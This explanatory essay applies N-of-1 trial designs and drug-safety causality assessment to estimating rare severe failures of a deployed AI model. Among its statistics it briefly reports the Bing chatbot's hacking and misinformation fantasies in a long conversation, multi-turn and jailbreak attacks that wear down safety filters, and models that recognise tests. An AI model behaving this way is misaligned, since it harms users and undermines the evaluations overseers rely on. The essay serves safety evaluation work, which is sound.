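# Testing a Single AI Model for Rare Severe Harms with N-of-1 Methods from Drug Safety

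## Why can ordinary testing miss rare severe harm?

An N-of-1 trial is a medical experiment on one person, who takes a treatment and a comparison several times in random order. Doctors run one to learn how a drug affects a particular patient, regardless of its effect on the average patient. In principle, the same design could be used to test a single AI model that very many people use and that rarely does something severely harmful. Such a design is worth looking for because the usual method, trying the model many times and counting the failures, works badly when failures are rare.

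### Models, runs and judges

A deployed model is one that a company has released to users. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, is at its core a fixed mathematical function. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes how this function takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and calls the function again, until the answer is complete. Two identical requests usually get different answers because the draws differ, even though the model stays the same. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled one prompt repeatedly on one model, they saw no harmful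 outputs at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

A model's context is everything it receives before it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far, files, tool results and stored memory. A run is one output from a given context, or one whole task if the model works as an agent and takes actions. A run fails if the output or an action meets a stated definition of severe harm. The judge is whoever or whatever applies that definition. It can be as crude as a list of banned words, or it can be a trained classifier or a human moderator.

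The base rate is the share of runs, in a stated kind of use, that end in failure. The per-prompt failure rate is the probability that one fixed prompt yields a failure. In theory, anyone with access to the model's probabilities could calculate the per-prompt rate exactly by adding up the probabilities of all the harmful answers. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens, so in practice testers estimate the rate from a sample of answers.

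### Three kinds of rarity

In *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024) express a model's risk as a sum over all possible types of user, conversations and outputs. Each term multiplies the probability of a type of user, the probability of a conversation given that user, the probability of an output given that conversation, and the harm the output does. They consider the sum impossible to compute because nobody has representative data for any of these factors. The formula is still useful for sorting failures, because a failure is rare if any of the three probabilities is small, and the tester's job depends on which one it is.

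Some failures are rare because few prompts provoke them. Suppose one prompt in a million reliably gets the model to give working instructions for making a poison. Running that prompt once would reveal the failure, but no amount of repeating the other 999,999 would. To find this kind of failure, a tester needs to try many different prompts.

The prompt may also be ordinary and the failure a rare output. If a prompt has a per-run failure rate of q, the chance of at least one failure in k runs is 1 − (1 − q)^k. At q = 1/1,000, a single run has a 0.1% chance of showing a failure, while a thousand runs have about a 63% chance of showing at least one. Many evaluations run each prompt once with randomness switched off, so that the model always picks the most likely token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) compared that practice with repeated sampling. In the more heavily safety-tuned models, very few prompts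 failed the single fixed run, but many that passed it produced harm under repeated sampling, and these prompts accounted for most of the models' remaining risk.

The last kind of rarity lies in the user or the situation. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, had a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, codenamed Sydney. The conversation began normally, and the chatbot produced fantasies about hacking and spreading misinformation only after Roose had moved to personal and abstract topics and asked a series of probing questions. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a related pattern, in which every exchange passes a safety filter by itself while the conversation as a whole gradually becomes unsafe. This kind of failure may be quite frequent once the situation arises, but ordinary testing misses it because the tests never include that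 situation.

Actual failures can combine all of these, and we learn little about one by measuring another. Nazeri and colleagues criticise earlier estimates for this reason. Those estimates used prompts drawn from datasets, so they focused on the chance of picking a bad prompt rather than the chance of a bad output on a given prompt.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose every run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all come out clean is then (1 − p)^n. A tester with a clean record can ask how large p could be before such a record became really surprising, and the usual threshold for surprise is 5%:

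(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues explained it to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when many were reporting zero deaths or complications from the new keyhole operations. They give the rule for n above 30. After 100 operations without a disaster, a surgeon can exclude only disaster rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

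For an AI model the arithmetic runs like this:

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A billion runs a day is a realistic figure. OpenAI (2025) put ChatGPT's traffic at more than 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, and a year later the company had over a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). For a model that runs a billion times a day, even three million tests without a failure, which is very thorough by normal standards, would be compatible with a thousand severe failures every day.

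A tester who sees one failure can still reach the same one-in-a-million bound, but needs about 4.7 million runs in total. With two failures, the total rises to about 6.3 million. These figures are based on the exact binomial bounds that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer falls to the chosen threshold, and the lower bound is the value at which the chance of seeing that many or more falls to it. With no failures, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which the rule of three approximates. A tester who wants both bounds at once splits the 5% between them, which raises the 3 in the rule to about 3.7.

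An upper bound on a failure rate shows only how high the rate is likely to be, though people often use it as an estimate of the rate itself. A model that never fails would also produce three million clean runs. If one developer tests a model 300 times and another tests a different model three million times, both without a failure, the second model has a far lower upper bound but may well be more dangerous. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% upper bounds, chosen for caution, can backfire when used in later predictions or decisions. It recommends openly stating what one believed before the test and updating that belief with the results.

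The test also depends on how accurately the judge identifies failures. If the judge misses half of them, the upper bound on the true failure rate doubles. Someone also has to read the judge's false alarms, and wrongly flagging one harmless output in 10,000 produces about 300 of them in three million runs.

### A bound holds only for what the tester sampled

All of this assumes that the runs are independent draws from the same distribution as the use one cares about. Papers that apply the method tend to state this assumption. For example, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson upper bound for the share of attacks that a safety filter misses, and assumes that its test attacks are independent samples from one fixed distribution. If real attacks come from a different distribution, the bound does not apply to them.

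*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters. It presents C3LLM, a method for putting certified bounds on the risk in whole conversations. The researchers took 28 harmful goals in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime from a public benchmark. For each goal, they had language models write milder questions around the topic, kept 100 of them, and linked questions with similar meanings into a network. A conversation is a route through the network, and the rule for choosing the route defines the distribution. One rule picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak, a text meant to defeat the model's safety training. Another follows linked questions, with or without requiring the last one to be close to the harmful goal. A third moves toward the goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses. For each specification,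 the researchers sampled 50 conversations, used GPT-4o as the judge and computed 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals.

Under random questions with jailbreaks, the median interval for cybercrime was 72% to 94% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's median interval rose to 20% to 47% when the questions adapted to its refusals. The two Claude results used the same model, harm category and judge, and differed only in the rule for choosing questions.

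The lowest upper bound for any model was 7.1%. Zero failures in 50 conversations gives that same bound, so no model could have scored better, and a test of this size can hardly separate a model that fails in one such conversation in a hundred from one that fails in one in a billion. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare models under attack, and 50 conversations are often enough for that. They did not measure a base rate among ordinary users, and could not have done so using distributions they built themselves.

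Certainty about individual prompts does not remove the limit. *BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds for one prompt at a time, without sampling. Extending these results to a population of prompts requires drawing a sample of them, so the guarantee becomes statistical and covers the population sampled.

### The same problem in flight software

Safety engineers ran into this problem decades before language models. The most quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In 1993, two papers concluded that testing could not show that a piece of software met such a requirement.

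Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* starts from the fact that software does not wear out; its faults are there from the first day. Failures look random because inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. If each input has probability p of hitting a fault, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same expression as before. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 units tested at once, the expected wait for the first failure is still 114 years.

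They also examined possible shortcuts. Programmers can plot how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs and extrapolate the line, but for one real program the line reached the required level only after 23 fixes, and finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Another shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and combine the versions' outputs by vote. The calculated failure rate is tiny if the versions fail independently, but Knight and Leveson had already run 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing also can't confirm independence at very low failure rates, because versions that fail together once in ten million hours would most likely show no shared failure in a century of testing.

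Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who starts from ignorance and sees a program run for some time without failure should give it even odds of lasting that long again. Even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing. Someone who wants even odds of a million hours after testing for only a thousand must already be nearly convinced of the program's reliability before starting. They add that reliability depends on the environment in which a product is used, and that no one knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that a later functional-safety standard, IEC 61508, recommends probabilistic testing with the caveat that ultra-high reliability is hard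 to demonstrate that way.

The argument applies only partly to language models. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that handle few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. Language models come close to this exception because a company can run thousands of copies at once, so three million runs would cost money but would not take centuries. But Butler and Finelli also point out that someone must decide whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it. Checking an agent's afternoon of work is harder than checking a rudder angle. The environment is also harder to test for, because people can type anything.

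### One model in service

Rare events are also hard to detect in drug trials, but researchers can recruit thousands of patients and randomly assign who gets the drug, so that differences between patients roughly even out. A deployed model has no such population. The company may run it on many machines, but every copy has the same parameters, so testing ten thousand copies amounts to testing one subject ten thousand times.

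Earlier models are a poor substitute for a population. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether the good history of similar products can justify confidence in a new program. They found that the history is a small sample and that the new product may differ from the earlier ones in some way that matters. They knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. Even if the products are similar, with no prior knowledge of the success rate, n successes in n attempts give an expected chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt succeeds. Five sound predecessors would give 6/7, or about 86%, which leaves a 14% chance of failure, far above one in a million. Updates raise the same difficulty, because a repair can introduce a new fault, and only long testing after the repair can show that it has not.

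A tester with only one model can still randomise which context the model receives, whether that context contains a suspected trigger, and the order of the versions. A doctor with a single patient is in much the same position, and medicine uses the N-of-1 trial for such cases.

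## How does an N-of-1 trial work?

In an N-of-1 trial, one patient stops and restarts a medicine at times chosen randomly in advance. A doctor who stops a patient's medicine and waits to see what happens is also experimenting on one person, but the timing makes the result unreliable. Patients tend to stop a drug when they feel worst, and they would probably have felt better soon afterwards anyway. They restart it when they feel well, and are then likely to feel worse whether or not the drug affects them. Howard, Wood and Francis (2022) explain in *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* how this habit alone can convince both patient and doctor that a harmless drug caused the symptoms.

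Researchers used this design long before it was called N-of-1. In the early 1900s, Cushny and Peebles gave patients at an asylum in Kalamazoo three sleeping drugs on different nights, with drug-free nights in between, and recorded the hours of sleep gained. They did not randomise the order. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) recounts how the statistician R. A. Fisher later argued for randomising, using a test of whether a colleague could taste if the milk had been poured before the tea. By the 1950s, researchers were running randomised trials in single patients to study arthritis treatments, laxatives and heroin as a cough suppressant. The term "N-of-1" dates from the 1980s, when Gordon Guyatt, David Sackett and others at McMaster University in Canada promoted the method for everyday medical practice. More than 2,000 patients have since taken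 part in published trials, according to *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025).

### The parts of the design

The trial divides time into periods. In each period the patient takes either the drug or a comparison, usually a placebo, which looks the same but contains no drug. *A methodological review of randomised n-of-1 trials* (Hawksworth, Chatters and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 trials reported between 2011 and 2023. The median trial had six periods, and the median period lasted two weeks.

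Someone who does not treat the patient randomises the order of the drug and placebo periods. With three periods of each, there are 20 possible orders. A trialist who expects the illness to change during the trial may prefer to randomise within successive pairs, so that each drug period has a placebo period next to it, but this leaves only eight orders. Tossing a coin for every period allows 64 orders, including one in which the patient receives only the drug and one in which they receive only the placebo.

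Blinding means that neither the patient nor the doctor knows which tablet is which until the end. About three quarters of the trials that Hawksworth and colleagues reviewed used it. It matters most when patients score their own symptoms, as they did in two thirds of those trials, because a person who expects a drug to cause muscle pain may get muscle pain from any tablet. This is the nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of the placebo effect. The pain is real, but the drug in the tablet does not cause it. (An AI model that can recognise a test poses a blinding problem of its own.)

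A drug may also keep acting after the patient stops taking it. To keep this carryover out of the next period's results, a trialist can leave a gap without treatment, called a washout, or start the next period immediately and ignore the scores from the early part of each period. Fewer than half of the reviewed trials had a washout, which typically lasted a week.

### What the random order proves

Suppose a patient scores muscle pain from 0 to 10 at the end of each period, and the draw and the scores come out like this:

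| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | Drug | Placebo | Placebo | Drug | Placebo | Drug |
| Pain score | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The average score is 7 on the drug and 3 on placebo, a difference of 4 points. To judge whether chance could have produced this difference, the trialist assumes that the drug had no effect on this patient. The six scores would then have been the same whatever treatment order had been drawn, and only their drug and placebo labels would have changed. So the trialist can calculate the difference for each of the 20 possible orders and count how many give a difference of at least 4 points. Only the actual order does, because it is the only one that puts the three highest scores under the drug. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/20, or 0.05.

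That is the smallest p-value a trial of this size can give, however bad the pain. If the patient had scored 6 in period 3 and 4 in period 4, two of the 20 orders would have given a difference at least as large, for a p-value of 0.10. If the trialist counts a difference in either direction, the smallest possible p-value is also 0.10. Taking scores every day makes each period's average more precise but doesn't lower this minimum, because the number of possible orders stays the same. Adding periods lowers it because there are more possible orders. Eight periods, with four on the drug, allow 70 orders and a p-value as low as 0.014.

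Statisticians call this a randomisation test. *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments* points out that the test needs no theoretical sampling distribution, because the draw supplies the distribution, and that its result is not an inference about a population. The result applies to this patient during the weeks of the trial.

Randomisation tests are rare in practice. Hawksworth and colleagues found only one among their 74 trials, while 17 trials used t-tests and 17 used regression models. An ordinary t-test treats the measurements as independent, but one person's symptoms on Tuesday usually resemble those on Monday, and ignoring this can create a false effect or hide a real one. Regression models can account for this similarity, but their results depend on the analyst's choices. Daza (2026), in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies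 and Single-Case Designs*, describes a trial in which researchers cut their own sleep to four hours on some nights and tracked their blood sugar. For the one person with enough data, the first model showed a small rise in blood sugar after short nights (p = 0.023). After the researchers adjusted the model, the evidence for that rise disappeared (p = 0.66).

A patient who checks the results every week and stops once the difference looks convincing has many chances to mistake random variation for a real effect. *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials* (Malenica, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents confidence intervals that stay valid however often someone checks.

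### Carryover and drift

A small p-value is evidence that the drug did something. Measuring how much it did takes stronger assumptions, which Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials*, set out formally. In their basic model the outcome Y at time k depends on three things:

Y_k = f(A_k, U, ε_k)

Here A_k is the treatment at that time, U stands for the patient's lasting characteristics, and ε_k is a random disturbance that affects only that measurement, such as a thunderstorm that raises blood pressure. The equation leaves out earlier treatments, so it rules out carryover. The equation also rules out a time trend, such as a slow recovery or a change of season, because the function f and the distribution of the disturbances stay the same throughout.

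If both assumptions hold, the difference between the two averages is an unbiased estimate of the drug's effect on this patient. When measurements vary equally under both treatments, the variance of the estimate is roughly σ²/(tα(1 − α)), where σ² is the variance of a single measurement, t is the number of measurements and α is the share of them taken on the drug. The estimate is most precise when half the measurements are taken on the drug. If the standard deviation of a patient's measurements is twice as large, the trial needs four times as many measurements for the same precision.

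Piccininni and colleagues applied this to two people who had tried the same acne gel for 16 days, alternating two days without it and two days with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first person's acne was 0.081 worse with the gel (95% confidence interval −0.013 to 0.175) and the second's was 0.094 better (0.040 to 0.148). The average effect was close to zero, though the gel appears to have helped the second person.

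The acne schedule was fixed rather than random, and the same paper argues that randomising adds nothing to the estimate if conditions stay constant. Random order is useful when nobody can be sure that they will. If the patient with muscle pain were recovering steadily, every score would be lower than the one before, and a doctor who chose to give the drug in the first three periods would wrongly blame it. A random draw produces that order only once in 20 times, and the randomisation test already allows for it, so the p-value stays valid under a trend, although the estimated effect size may be badly off.

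If the drug still causes pain in the following placebo period, this carryover raises the placebo scores and hides part of the difference between drug and placebo. Sometimes no washout is long enough. For example, if a vaccine gives lifelong immunity, a trial can't then measure how well a second vaccine against the same disease works in that person.

Liang and Recht (2023), in *Randomization Inference When N Equals One*, note that these requirements have mostly confined the design to chronic conditions that acute medications can treat. The drug must act and wear off quickly, and the patient's baseline must stay roughly constant. They propose modelling the carryover instead of waiting for it to pass:

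y_t = g_0 x_t + g_1 x_(t−1) + g_2 x_(t−2) + … + e_t

The treatment x is 1 on days with the drug and 0 on other days, g_s is the effect that remains s days after a dose, and e_t is everything else. The model assumes that the effects of successive doses add up and a dose works the same way whenever the patient takes it. In a simulated 35-day comparison of two drugs whose effects halved daily, switching at random every day gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.03 for the immediate effect, compared with 0.83 for a design that waited five days between treatments.

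### Pooling several patients

Many N-of-1 trials come in a series, in which several people follow the same protocol. In about two thirds of the trials that Hawksworth and colleagues reviewed, researchers combined the patients' data or planned to. Under the basic model, averaging the individual estimates gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect in the population the patients came from.

Pooling can also improve the estimate for one person. Araujo and colleagues explain that a doctor with no trial data on a new patient should rely on the average from earlier patients, but can ignore that average after an extremely long trial in the new patient. Between these extremes, the best estimate is a weighted average of the earlier patients' results and the new patient's own, with more weight on the new patient's results as they accumulate.

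### SAMSON

Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, but most people who start them stop taking them, usually because of side effects. Yet blinded trials in more than 80,000 people found no more symptoms on statins than on placebo. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports on SAMSON, a British series of N-of-1 trials that investigated this contradiction.

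The trial randomised 60 people who had abandoned statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks of starting. Each received twelve monthly bottles in random order: four of a statin (atorvastatin, 20 mg), four of placebo and four empty. Every day they scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 on a phone app. They could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill. The main analysis replaced their later scores for that month with statistical estimates, so that relief after stopping would not make the symptoms on tablets look milder. Forty-nine people completed the year.

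| Month | Mean symptom score (95% confidence interval) | Months stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| No tablet | 8.0 (4.7 to 11.3) | – |
| Placebo | 15.4 (12.1 to 18.7) | 38 of 221 |
| Statin | 16.3 (13.0 to 19.6) | 46 of 213 |

People felt clearly worse on statin tablets than on no tablets, so their complaints were genuine. But they felt almost as bad on placebo, and the difference between statin and placebo could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The researchers calculated a nocebo ratio, the rise in symptoms on placebo divided by the rise on the statin. It was 0.90, meaning that 90% of the extra symptoms on statin tablets also appeared on placebo.

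The empty bottles made this calculation possible. Without them, high symptom scores on both tablets could have meant that these people ached all the time, or that the statin's effects lasted into the placebo months. The lower scores in the empty-bottle months are evidence against both explanations. However, participants could see that a bottle was empty, so the comparison between taking tablets and taking none was not blind.

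Neither the severity of symptoms after starting a tablet nor the relief after stopping it distinguished the statin from placebo. Within three days of stopping, symptom scores fell by more than half on 50% of occasions with the statin and 60% with placebo. A doctor who saw such a quick recovery in the clinic would probably have blamed the statin.

The researchers originally planned to calculate a nocebo ratio for each person and average the results. They assumed that everyone who had given up statins would feel much worse on a statin than on nothing. Some did not, and a few felt better, so the ratio's denominator, the statin score minus the no-tablet score, came close to zero or turned negative. For someone who scores 10 with no tablet, 14 on placebo and 10.5 on the statin, the ratio is 4/0.5, or 8. If the statin score is one point lower, the ratio is −8. The individual ratios averaged 2.2,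 with a 95% confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7, which is too wide to be useful. On independent statistical advice, the researchers pooled the scores first and then calculated one ratio.

Individual participants could still learn something from their daily scores. One had severe symptoms all year, whatever the bottle contained. Another, who had previously given up two statins, had almost none, and a third felt ill on both statin and placebo. Six months after the trial, half of the 60 participants were taking statins again, but there was no comparison group, so it is unknown how many would have restarted without the trial.

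### StatinWISE

*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger series, StatinWISE, with 200 people who had stopped a statin or were thinking of stopping because of muscle symptoms. Each was to take the same dose of atorvastatin for three two-month periods and placebo for three. To avoid carryover, participants scored their muscle symptoms from 0 to 10 only in the last seven days of each period. The researchers acknowledge that two months may not have been long enough for everyone.

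StatinWISE's main analysis covered the 151 people who gave scores on both statin and placebo. Scores averaged 0.11 points lower on the statin (95% confidence interval −0.36 to 0.14), so on average the statin did not make muscle symptoms noticeably worse. Eighteen people withdrew with intolerable muscle symptoms during a statin period and 13 during a placebo period. The trial had no tablet-free periods, so it could not separate a nocebo effect from aches that people would have had anyway.

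The conclusions about individuals were weaker than the group result. The researchers told 17 of the 113 people who received their results that statins might be contributing to their symptoms, because their average symptom score was at least one point higher on the statin. But the trial used only eight of the possible treatment orders, so a randomisation test on one person's results could not have given a p-value below 1/8.

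### Frequent, reversible and tolerable outcomes

Both trials studied frequent, temporary symptoms that do no lasting damage. SAMSON excluded people who had suffered dangerous side effects such as rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. StatinWISE excluded people with persistent unexplained muscle pain and levels of a muscle enzyme at least five times the normal limit. The trials therefore provide little evidence about the rare cases in which a statin injures muscle.

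Herrett and colleagues put the excess risk of myopathy, the muscle disease that can lead to rhabdomyolysis, at about one case for every 10,000 people treated with a statin for a year. If all 200 StatinWISE participants had finished the trial, they would have spent a combined 100 years on the statin, and the expected number of excess cases would have been about 0.01. *N of 1 trials and the optimal individualisation of drug treatments* advises that for conditions that come in attacks, such as migraine or seizures, each period should be long enough for an attack to occur. Applying that advice to statin myopathy would require treatment periods of about 10,000 years.

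The same arithmetic applies to an AI model. Suppose a suspected trigger raises the failure rate from zero to one in a million runs. If the tester does six blocks of 1,000 runs, three of them with the trigger, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 0.3%.

One case would also be weak evidence. If a patient developed myopathy in only one of six periods, and it was a drug period, ten of the 20 possible orders would have put the drug in that period, so the p-value would be 0.5. The p-value would fall to 0.05 only if the patient fell ill in all three drug periods and in none of the placebo periods. No doctor would plan a trial that required this, and doctors seldom give a drug again after even one severe reaction.

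## How is a severe reaction traced to a drug without a trial?

When a patient's liver fails soon after starting a new drug, nobody can put that patient through six randomised periods to find out why. The doctor can report the case, and someone at the drug company or the regulator then judges from the file whether the drug was responsible, which specialists call causality assessment. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) cites a review that found 34 methods. Most use much the same clues but combine them differently, according to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* (Hammad, Afsar and colleagues, 2023). Two of the clues come from stopping the drug and starting it again.

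### Dechallenge and rechallenge

In a dechallenge, the patient stops taking the suspected drug, and the result is positive if the reaction goes away. In a rechallenge, the patient takes the drug again after recovering, and the result is positive if the reaction comes back. Hammad and colleagues count a positive rechallenge among the strongest kinds of evidence in drug safety, as long as the diagnosis is certain. They give a positive dechallenge less weight because some illnesses come and go on their own. If doctors also treat the reaction, they can't tell whether the treatment or stopping the drug helped.

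A positive rechallenge could still be a coincidence, and how likely that is depends on how often the event happens without the drug. If a patient has headaches in half of all weeks, a headache in the week after restarting a drug proves almost nothing. But if sudden liver injury would otherwise occur in this patient in one week out of 100,000, a second injury in the week after restarting would be very hard to attribute to chance. A randomisation test does not use this background rate, which is why one case of muscle disease in a six-period trial gives a p-value of only 0.5. The argument assumes that the first injury did not make a second one more likely. Someone with an undiagnosed liver disease may well have another flare with or without the drug, so assessors have to rule out such causes first.

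Anderson and Borlak (2011), in *Correlation versus Causation*, describe two patients from a set of 226 German reports of liver and bile-duct problems in people taking the painkiller flupirtine. One was a 32-year-old man whose liver enzymes rose to four times the normal limit after three days on the drug. His doctors stopped both flupirtine and pregabalin, another of his medicines, so it was unclear which had caused the rise. When he took pregabalin again six days later, one enzyme reached 28 times the limit, which made flupirtine an unlikely cause. The other was a 53-year-old woman with jaundice and an enzyme level 31 times the limit. Her levels fell after she stopped flupirtine and rose again when she restarted it.

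Few of the other reports were as clear. In 56 of them, the patient improved after stopping flupirtine and at least one other drug that can harm the liver.

### The danger of trying again

Rechallenge with halothane, an anaesthetic, can be fatal. *Drug rechallenge following drug-induced liver injury* (Hunt, Papay and colleagues, 2017) describes two series of patients whose livers the drug had injured. Nearly half of those who received it again within a month died. After a longer gap, fewer than 12% died, according to *Mitochondrial and immunoallergic injury increase risk of positive drug rechallenge* (Hunt, 2010). One likely reason is that halothane damages mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, and the liver needs up to several weeks to replace them. A second dose before then reaches a weakened liver. The immune system may also react faster and more strongly to a drug it has encountered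 before. In N-of-1 trials, both effects are called carryover, and no washout reliably removes the immune effect.

For other drugs the danger is smaller but still serious. Hunt and colleagues cite a Spanish registry in which 13% of patients with a positive rechallenge died or needed a liver transplant, and a separate series of 88 positive rechallenges with two deaths. *Rechallenge in idiosyncratic drug-induced liver injury* (Pinazo-Bandera, Niu and colleagues, 2024) reports 58 patients with a positive rechallenge among 1,418 patients in the Spanish registry and a Latin American one. One of the 58 died of liver failure, one needed a transplant, and in 24% of cases the second injury was more severe than the first. These percentages cover only people whose injury came back, so they overstate the overall risk of taking a suspected drug again.

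In 71% of the 58 cases the re-exposure was an accident, usually because nobody had recognised the first injury as a drug reaction. Only 14% of the patients took the drug again because they had no alternative treatment. *IQ DILI Consensus Opinion* (2025) does not encourage rechallenge even in clinical trials, where staff can monitor patients closely. Hunt and colleagues would consider it for a critical medicine if no safer alternative exists, the benefit outweighs the risk and the patient gives informed consent. A tester can re-run an AI model on a context that once led to harm without injuring anyone, provided the run is cut off from the outside world.

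### How often the reaction comes back

Outcomes were known for 14 of the flupirtine patients who took the drug again, and in 13 of them (93%) the symptoms came back or got worse. This figure is not a reliable estimate of how often flupirtine injuries recur, because most of these patients had restarted the drug without medical supervision. A patient who does that and feels fine has little reason to tell a doctor, and a doctor who hears of it has little reason to file a report. Suppose the injury really returned in 30 of every 100 people who restarted the drug. If all 30 cases were reported but only one in 30 of the uneventful restarts was, the recurrence rate among the reports would still be 93%.

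Studies that follow everyone who restarts a drug avoid this problem. Hunt and colleagues describe trials of the cancer drug pazopanib, and Hunt describes trials of the Alzheimer's drug tacrine. *Rechallenge after anti-tuberculosis drug-induced liver injury in a high HIV prevalence cohort* followed hospital patients in Cape Town. For comparison, the review *Atorvastatin-associated liver injury* gives results from French drug-safety reports on patients who restarted that statin.

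| Drug | Source of the cases | Liver injury returned |
|---|---|---|
| Flupirtine | German safety reports | 13 of 14 |
| Atorvastatin | French safety reports | 12 of 16 |
| Pazopanib | Clinical trials | 39 of 103 |
| Tacrine | Clinical trials | 48 of 145 |
| Tuberculosis drugs | Patients followed in a trial | 14 of 79 |

Differences between the drugs explain part of the gap. The pazopanib figure is probably also low because the trials excluded patients with signs of an allergic reaction and most patients restarted on a reduced dose. But the two highest rates come from the two collections of reports, where selection is most likely. The registries that Pinazo-Bandera and colleagues used did not record negative rechallenges, so they can't give a recurrence rate.

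The trials also show that a negative rechallenge does not rule out the drug as the cause, because a drug can injure a patient once and not do so again. In many patients who restarted tacrine, liver enzymes rose again and then returned to normal while they kept taking it, apparently because their livers had adapted.

### The Naranjo scale

Of the 226 flupirtine reports, 212 had no rechallenge with a known outcome. Assessors usually have to rely on weaker evidence, and a checklist is meant to make them all weigh it in the same way. The best-known checklist, published in 1981 by Naranjo, Busto and colleagues in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, has ten questions with points for each answer and zero for every "Don't know".

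| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do earlier reports conclusively describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Could something else have caused the reaction by itself? | −1 | +2 |
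| 6. Did the reaction return on placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic concentration of the drug in the blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 |
| 8. Was the reaction worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Has the patient reacted similarly to this drug or a related one before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

Totals run from −4 to +13. A score of 9 or more makes the reaction "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

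In an invented case, a 50-year-old woman develops jaundice three weeks after starting a painkiller whose leaflet already lists liver injury. Blood tests confirm the injury, and a full investigation finds no other cause. She takes no other medicines and has never had a similar reaction. She stops the tablets and recovers. Nobody measures the drug in her blood, changes the dose, gives her a placebo or tries the drug again.

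She gets one point for the earlier reports, two for the order of events, one for recovering after she stopped the drug, two for the absence of other causes and one for the blood tests. The total is 7, so the reaction is rated "probable". A positive rechallenge would raise it to 9, or "definite". If she had also been taking another drug that could have injured her liver, she would score three points lower on question 5, and her total of 4 would make the reaction only "possible".

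The instructions in LiverTox, the US National Institutes of Health's reference on liver injury from drugs, allow a rater to answer yes to question 4 without a rechallenge if the link between drug and reaction is well known and a rechallenge would be unsafe or unethical. If the painkiller's effect on the liver were well known, this exception would make the woman's case "definite" with no new evidence about her. The rater would also be counting the same background knowledge twice, in questions 1 and 4.

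### How well assessors agree

Naranjo and colleagues first asked six doctors and pharmacists to sort 63 published cases using only definitions of the four categories. Pairs of raters chose the same category in 41% to 57% of cases. Six weeks later the raters used the questionnaire, and agreement rose to between 83% and 92%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.21–0.37 to 0.69–0.86. The raters disagreed most about question 5, on other causes, where changing the answer from yes to no moves the score by three points.

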